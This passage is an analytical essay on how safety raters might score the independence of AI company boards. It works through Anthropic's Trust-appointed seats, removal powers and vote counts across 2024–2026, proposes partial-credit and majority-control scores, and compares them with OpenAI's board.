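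Suppose all seven seats are full and one Trust appointee joins the executives and Razavi in approving a release by four votes to three. The trustees could then replace her with someone who opposed the release, unless she held the seat that needs the nominating committee's consent. With the replacement in place, the board could vote four to three to withdraw the model.

Replacing a director takes time. A new majority can still dismiss a chief executive whom the old one kept, but it can't undo harm that a model has already caused. The trustees' power to replace directors may therefore do more good before a vote, if directors know that the trustees are paying attention and might use it.

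The founders have a similar power over the other three seats, including Razavi's. Neither the trustees nor the founders can choose the entire board, so each group can discipline only its own directors.

Zinner reports that existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, after giving notice to the board's nominating committee. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee, so she can object to a proposed trustee before the appointment, although notice doesn't give her a veto.

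If removing a director also takes a majority, three of the four trustees in office at the time of the listing would have to agree, and if they tied, the director would stay on the board.

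## Rating board independence with partial credit

Some organizations that grade AI labs on safety also consider governance. A board like Anthropic's is hard to grade. When the company went public, three of its six directors were outsiders whom the Trust had probably chosen, two were executives and one was a fund partner. Partial credit seems fairer to such a board than a pass or fail. But if a rater scores each director and averages the scores, the average can stay almost the same while control of the board changes.

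### How published ratings treat boards

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) gave Anthropic a B for governance and accountability, the best grade among nine companies, and OpenAI a C. Seven experts graded each company, and each decided how to weigh the evidence. The institute published the average of their grades but kept the individual grades confidential.

Anthropic's B covers four indicators. Three concern whistleblowing and only one, "Company Structure & Mandate", could cover the board, so the B is not a grade for its board. OpenAI's C is one point lower on the American grading scale. If the experts weighted the four indicators equally, company structure could explain the whole gap only if they would have given Anthropic an A for it and OpenAI an F.

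One of the experts, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which helped write *Not For Private Gain*, the critical review of OpenAI's governance. But if one of the seven experts lowers a grade by a full letter, the average falls by only about 0.14 points, so her view alone would not explain OpenAI's lower grade.

The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, 12 days after Jay Kreps left Anthropic's board and the Trust's appointees lost their majority. An expert who relied on the company's April announcement would have graded the board as it was before he left.

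A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) awarded partial credit on much narrower criteria. One was whether a company "has a dedicated risk committee at the management level that meets regularly", on which Anthropic and OpenAI both scored 0%. Anthropic scored 25% for naming people responsible for each major risk, 75% for its rules on whether to go ahead with a decision, and 75% for its procedures after an incident. Its average for decision-making was 44%, which doesn't show that it had no such committee.

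AI Lab Watch (2025) gave Anthropic 27%, Google DeepMind 21% and OpenAI 17% in the July 2025 version of its scorecard. None of the seven categories that made up the score, from risk assessment to planning, covered boards. The original 2024 scorecard had a category for internal governance, but one critic complained at the time that it depended heavily on whether a company was a nonprofit or a public benefit corporation, and that about half the points were for whistleblower policies and not making staff sign non-disparagement agreements. Stein-Perlman, who ran the site, stopped maintaining it in September 2025, before the Trust's appointees gained their majority.

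Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), which advises investors on how to vote, divides directors of American companies into three categories: executives, other directors who are not independent, and independent directors. When ISS checks whether a board has an independent majority, it gives no partial credit for directors in the second category and counts them the same as executives.

The technology news site The Information came closest to a rule for boards with several kinds of director when it ranked 30 private American companies in 2017. Board composition made up half of a company's score, and the percentage of independent directors made up a third of that half. Shareholders' rights made up a quarter of the score. Companies did better on this measure if preferred shareholders elected more directors relative to common shareholders, because this suggested that founders had less control.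 If a founder could cast extra votes on the board, each extra vote counted as another seat.

The Information's method suits an ordinary start-up, but applied literally to Anthropic, it would lower the company's score as if the founders controlled the Trust's seats. Class T is common stock, so the method would count those seats as ones that common shareholders fill.

None of these ratings appears to have a published rule for a board whose directors answer to different groups.

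### An illustrative rule

The following rule illustrates how partial credit might work, but it is not an established method. An executive scores 0, an investor representative 0.5, and a Trust-appointed outsider 1. The board's score is the average over its filled seats. An executive still scores 0 if the Trust appointed her, because she works under the chief executive.

| Date | Anthropic's directors | Points | Score |
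| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2024 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Yasmin Razavi, Kreps | 1.5 of 4 | 0.38 |
| June 2025 | The same four and Reed Hastings | 2.5 of 5 | 0.50 |
| Late April 2026 | The same five, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan | 4.5 of 7 | 0.64 |
| June 2026 | The same seven without Kreps | 3.5 of 6 | 0.58 |
| November 2026, at the listing | The same six, as far as is known | 3.5 of 6 | 0.58 |

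The 2026 scores are based on the assumption that Liddell held one of the Trust's seats. If common shareholders elected him instead, the rule has no score for him. Giving him 0.5 would lower the April score to 0.57 and the June score to 0.50.

Razavi's score at the listing is also debatable, because investors no longer elected their own director and the founders could probably replace her. If she scores 0, the board scores 0.50, even though nobody had joined or left since June.

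The 0.5 for an investor representative is the most arbitrary number in the rule. A fund partner is usually independent of management but not of investors, so the 0.5 averages a 1 and a 0. A rater worried about a chief executive who misleads the board might give her 1, while a rater worried about investor pressure to release a model early might give her 0.

A Trust appointee's score of 1 is also debatable if she owns shares in the company or has ties to its management. The next table shows how much the scores depend on these choices.

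| Date | Original rule | Investor at 0 | Investor at 1 | One Trust appointee at 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2024 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| June 2025 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Late April 2026 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| June 2026 and the listing | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Lowering the investor's score from 0.5 to 0 reduces the board's average by the same amount as lowering one Trust appointee's score from 1 to 0.5. A reader who saw only the average could not tell which change the rater had made.

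The boards stay in the same order whatever score between 0 and 1 the investor gets. The rule is therefore fairly reliable for judging whether Anthropic's board became more or less independent by this measure, but much less reliable for judging whether it was independent enough. If the pass mark were 0.5, the June 2025 board would pass under the original rule but fail if the investor scored 0.

Shareholdings could soon lower every Trust appointee's score. Anthropic adopted a new pay policy for outside directors in September 2026. They will receive $100,000 a year in cash and, from the 2027 annual meeting, $325,000 a year in stock, according to Financial Express. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports an offering price of $83, at which the annual stock award would be about 3,900 shares.

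If a Trust appointee loses half a point for owning any shares, all three would score 0.5 and the same six-person board's score would fall from 0.58 to 0.33. That seems too harsh. A 10% fall in the share price would cost a director $32,500 on one year's award, which would hardly matter to Hastings but might matter to a professor. A fairer rule would compare a director's shares with her total wealth, but directors don't have to disclose their wealth.

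### Boards with the same score

Anthropic's score fell only from 0.64 to 0.58 between late April and June 2026, and the fall is between 0.05 and 0.07 whatever score the investor gets. Yet in that time the Trust's appointees lost their majority, and because Dario Amodei had a casting vote, their share of the voting power fell from 100% to a third.

The average changes a little whenever a director joins or leaves, but control of the board changes only when a group gains or loses enough votes to win. Three hypothetical seven-member boards show how much the two can diverge.

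| Executives | Investor representatives | Outside Trust appointees | Score | Who can pass a proposal alone? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 0.57 | The Trust appointees |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.57 | No group |
| 0 | 6 | 1 | 0.57 | The investor representatives |

If the decision is whether to hold back a profitable but dangerous model, these boards might behave very differently.

Giving investors a different score would separate these three boards but would make other boards tie. If investors get 0, for example, a board of three Trust appointees and four executives scores 0.43. A board of three Trust appointees, two executives and two investor representatives gets the same score, even though executives control only the first board.

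Empty seats also complicate the rating. The Tech Portal reported at the listing that the Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, but the board had only six members, and the Trust had probably elected just three of them.

Averaging over occupied seats ignores vacancies, so a departure can raise the score. If Razavi left the board of six, its score would rise from 0.58 to 0.60, although the Trust would be no better at choosing directors. Counting empty seats as 0 works better. The score would then have fallen from 0.64 in April to 0.50 in June, but that score still wouldn't show whether the Trust's appointees had a majority.

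### Four scores instead of one

A rating can avoid these problems by giving separate scores for the directors, for majority control, for removal and for disclosure.

The rater should score each director separately and add a short note on her financial stake and her ties to management, investors and whoever appointed her. Partial credit works well because such ties vary in strength. The rater should not average the scores, because an average does not show whether independent directors have a majority of the board's votes.

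Majority control depends on what a group of directors can do, so each level of partial credit can be tied to their actual voting power. At Anthropic, the score would be 1 if the outside Trust appointees could pass an ordinary proposal without anyone else's vote, 0.5 if they could only block one, and 0 if they could do neither.

The removal score depends on who can replace the directors. A board would score 1 if a body independent of management could remove most of the directors and management could neither take part in that decision nor reverse it. It would score 0.5 if management could take part in the decision or reverse it, but only with other people's votes, and 0 if management could do so alone.

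The disclosure score measures whether outsiders can check the other three scores. A company would score 1 for publishing everything they need, 0.5 for publishing some of it, and 0 for publishing almost nothing.

Anthropic's scores for majority control change much more sharply than its average.

| Date | Average | Majority control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2024 | 0.38 | 0 |
| June 2025 | 0.50 | 0 |
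| Late April 2026 | 0.64 | 1 |
| June 2026 | 0.58 | 0 |
| November 2026, at the listing | 0.50 or 0.58 | 0 or 0.5 |

The score for June 2026 is 0 because Dario Amodei has a casting vote. If Anthropic removed that vote from the charter it adopted at the listing, the three Trust appointees could block a proposal and the score would be 0.5.

Anthropic scores 0.5 for removal at the listing. The founders include both executive directors, and on thezvi's reading they can overrule the Trust only if the employees join them.

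*AI Safety Lab Independence*, from a little-known project called Failure First, already rates 17 organizations separately on how much they disclose and on whether anyone has the authority to veto a decision on safety grounds. It also rates them on an overall 21-point scale, which has the same drawback as any other total.

The Future of Life Institute already collects some of the facts needed for separate scores. In its recommendations for Google DeepMind, it notes that outsiders cannot tell which internal body could stop a release without the executives' agreement. This finding is more useful for understanding control than Google DeepMind's C- for governance.

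### Scoring undisclosed terms

A rater often has to score a rule that the company has not published. The simplest approach is to give no credit for it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions. A company got a point only if its own public documents showed that it had done what the question asked.

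They acknowledged that a company might have kept a promise without publishing evidence, and might have had good reasons for secrecy. Companies averaged only 17% on protecting their model weights, the files that contain a trained model, and 11 of the 16 scored 0. Some of them may have protected the weights well but kept their methods secret to avoid helping thieves.

Security is a much weaker excuse for secrecy about a board, because publishing the rule that decides a tied vote, or the number of stockholders needed to overrule a trust, would not help anyone steal a model. A company also has an obvious reason to publish rules that make its board look independent. A rater therefore has more reason to be suspicious of a secret voting rule than of a secret security measure.

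Even so, scoring an unknown as 0 can be misleading. In 2023, for example, Anthropic did not disclose how large a supermajority of stockholders was needed to override the Trust. The right score for removal could have been anything from 0 to 1, depending on the threshold and who held the votes.

A rater who chose 0 would have raised the score to 0.5 after reading the registration statement in 2026. The higher score would have made the Trust appear to have grown stronger, although much of the change was in what outsiders knew. Some of the change was real, because Anthropic had also created new share classes. A rater who had given a range of 0 to 1 would have narrowed it to 0.5 and raised the disclosure score, and this would have been more accurate.

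Scores can also depend on whether a company answers questions. *Questions for labs* records that AI Lab Watch raised Anthropic's overall score from 45 to 48 after an employee sent corrections. No other lab had sent substantive corrections. Anthropic may have deserved the three extra points, but other labs might have gained as many if they had replied.

In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, the five companies that answered its survey also had the five highest overall scores. Only one of the 37 indicators gives credit for taking part, which is too little to explain the pattern. Companies with better safety practices may be more willing to answer, or the answers may have persuaded the experts to give those five companies credit for things that other companies also do.

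A range is harder to read than a single number, and a secretive company might advertise only the top of its range. A rater who has to publish one number should use the bottom of the range and state clearly that any higher score depends on unpublished terms. The company can then improve its score by publishing them.

The rater can make the disclosure score more precise by splitting it into yes-or-no questions, as Wang and colleagues did. Has the company published the list of decisions that need more than a majority? Has it identified the group that elected each director? Until September 2026, the answer to the first question for Anthropic would have been no, regardless of what its confidential list contained.

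### Credit for powers that nobody has used

The dispute over Anthropic's board in September 2024 was partly about whether to give credit for seats the Trust had not yet filled. The five-person board the company's defender expected from November would have scored 0.70 if all three Trust appointees were outsiders, compared with 0.38 for the actual board.

If one of those three seats had gone to Daniela Amodei, as the critic warned, the expected score would have been 0.50, the board's actual score in June 2025. A rater who had given full credit in advance would have overstated the board's independence for more than a year.

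For seats, credit should depend on who actually sits on the board. The power to remove directors is different, because it can influence them even if the trustees never use it. If a rater gave credit only after the trustees had dismissed someone, the trustees could improve Anthropic's rating by dismissing a director who had done nothing wrong.

It would be better to give credit for a power in the company's legal documents and note whether anyone has used it. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* warns that power inside an AI company may not match what is on paper, and cites OpenAI as an example. Readers who saw a score of 0.5 for removal with the note "no known use" would know that the score is based on documents rather than experience.

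### Appointments made to improve a score

Once a rating matters, companies have a reason to choose directors who improve it. Under the illustrative rule, any outsider in the Trust's empty seat would raise Anthropic's score from 0.58 to 0.64, even one who knew nothing about AI and agreed with management about everything. If Daniela Amodei then left the board but remained president, the score would rise to 0.75, even if the chief executive still relied on her advice and the board knew less about the company without her.

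The Information's ranking had a similar weakness because it rewarded larger boards, so a company could improve its position by adding almost anyone. Failure First argues more broadly that when safety programs at AI labs lack real independence, they end up pursuing certifications and benchmark scores instead of reducing harm.

Separate scores do not solve this problem and could make it worse. Filling the empty seat with a compliant outsider would raise Anthropic's score for majority control from 0 to 1, a much larger reward than if the scores were averaged.

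A rater can best correct for a director's ties to management in her individual score. The rater could ask who proposed her, whether she had worked with the executives before, and whether she had ever opposed a chief executive while serving on another board. If management proposed her, she might score 0.5 instead of 1, and the rater could then leave her out of the count for majority control. If the company refuses to disclose who proposed her, its disclosure score should be lower.

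A director's knowledge of AI safety belongs in a separate note. She can understand a model's dangers very well and still depend on the chief executive, as many of the lab's own researchers do. Adding points for expertise to an independence score would make the score even harder to interpret.

### An average or a majority test?

A rater could drop partial credit and ask only whether Trust-appointed outsiders hold most of the occupied seats. This test needs no arbitrary score for a fund partner. Anthropic would fail it in September 2024 and June 2025, pass in late April 2026, and fail again from 22 May, the day Kreps left.

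But a board with three Trust appointees out of six gets the same result on the test as a board with none. A company also gets no credit for progress. Anthropic failed in 2024 with one outside Trust appointee and again in 2025 with two, although the second appointment made it harder for the executives to win a vote without outside support.

A majority test is also very sensitive to mistakes. If Daniela Amodei, rather than Liddell, was the fourth Trust appointee in April 2026, outsiders chosen by the Trust held only three of the seven seats and the board never passed the test. The average would change less, falling from 0.64 to 0.57 if Liddell scored 0.5. A rater who isn't sure who elected a director should therefore report both possible results of the majority test.

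The result also depends on which kind of independence the rater is testing. At the listing, Anthropic's board had an independent majority under a test like Nasdaq's, which counts Razavi as independent, but not under a test that excludes her because she works for an investor. Both results are correct. Someone who wants to know whether the board could dismiss Dario Amodei for misleading it needs the first, while someone worried that investors would resist a costly delay needs the second.

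A majority test is better for rating control, because boards normally decide by majority. Its main weakness is that it doesn't distinguish directors who can block a proposal from those who can't. The three-step score for majority control makes that distinction and still changes when the majority changes. Partial credit is most useful for rating individual directors, whose shareholdings, friendships and business ties differ in degree.

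### OpenAI's scores

Under the illustrative rule, OpenAI's board looks much more independent than Anthropic's. The nonprofit appoints all nine of the company's directors. If the eight who don't work there count as outside appointees and Sam Altman scores 0, the board scores 0.89. Critics question the business ties of Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, David Vélez and Robin Vince. If those four score 0.5 each, the board still scores 0.67, compared with at most 0.58 for Anthropic's board at its listing under the original rule.

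The four separate scores give a more mixed result.

| Score | Anthropic at the listing | OpenAI in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Directors | Executives 0; Razavi 0 to 0.5; three outsiders 0.5 to 1 | Altman 0; eight outsiders 0.5 to 1 |
| Majority control | 0 or 0.5 | 1 |
| Removal | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Disclosure | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both companies score 0.5 for removal, but for different reasons. At Anthropic, the founders and employees can overrule the Trust. At OpenAI, most of the people who would decide whether to remove a company director, including Altman, would be judging themselves or a colleague. The reason should appear beside each 0.5 in a rating.

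Neither company gets full marks for disclosure. Anthropic has published its directors' pay and shareholdings but had not published the trust agreement as of early October 2026. OpenAI's agreement with California is public, but the company has not explained why it considers each director independent.

OpenAI's November 2023 board, a useful check on the illustrative rule, had three executives and three outsiders. If each outsider scores 1 and each executive scores 0, that board scores 0.50, far below the current board's 0.89. Yet the 2023 board was able to dismiss the chief executive because one of the other executives voted with the outsiders.
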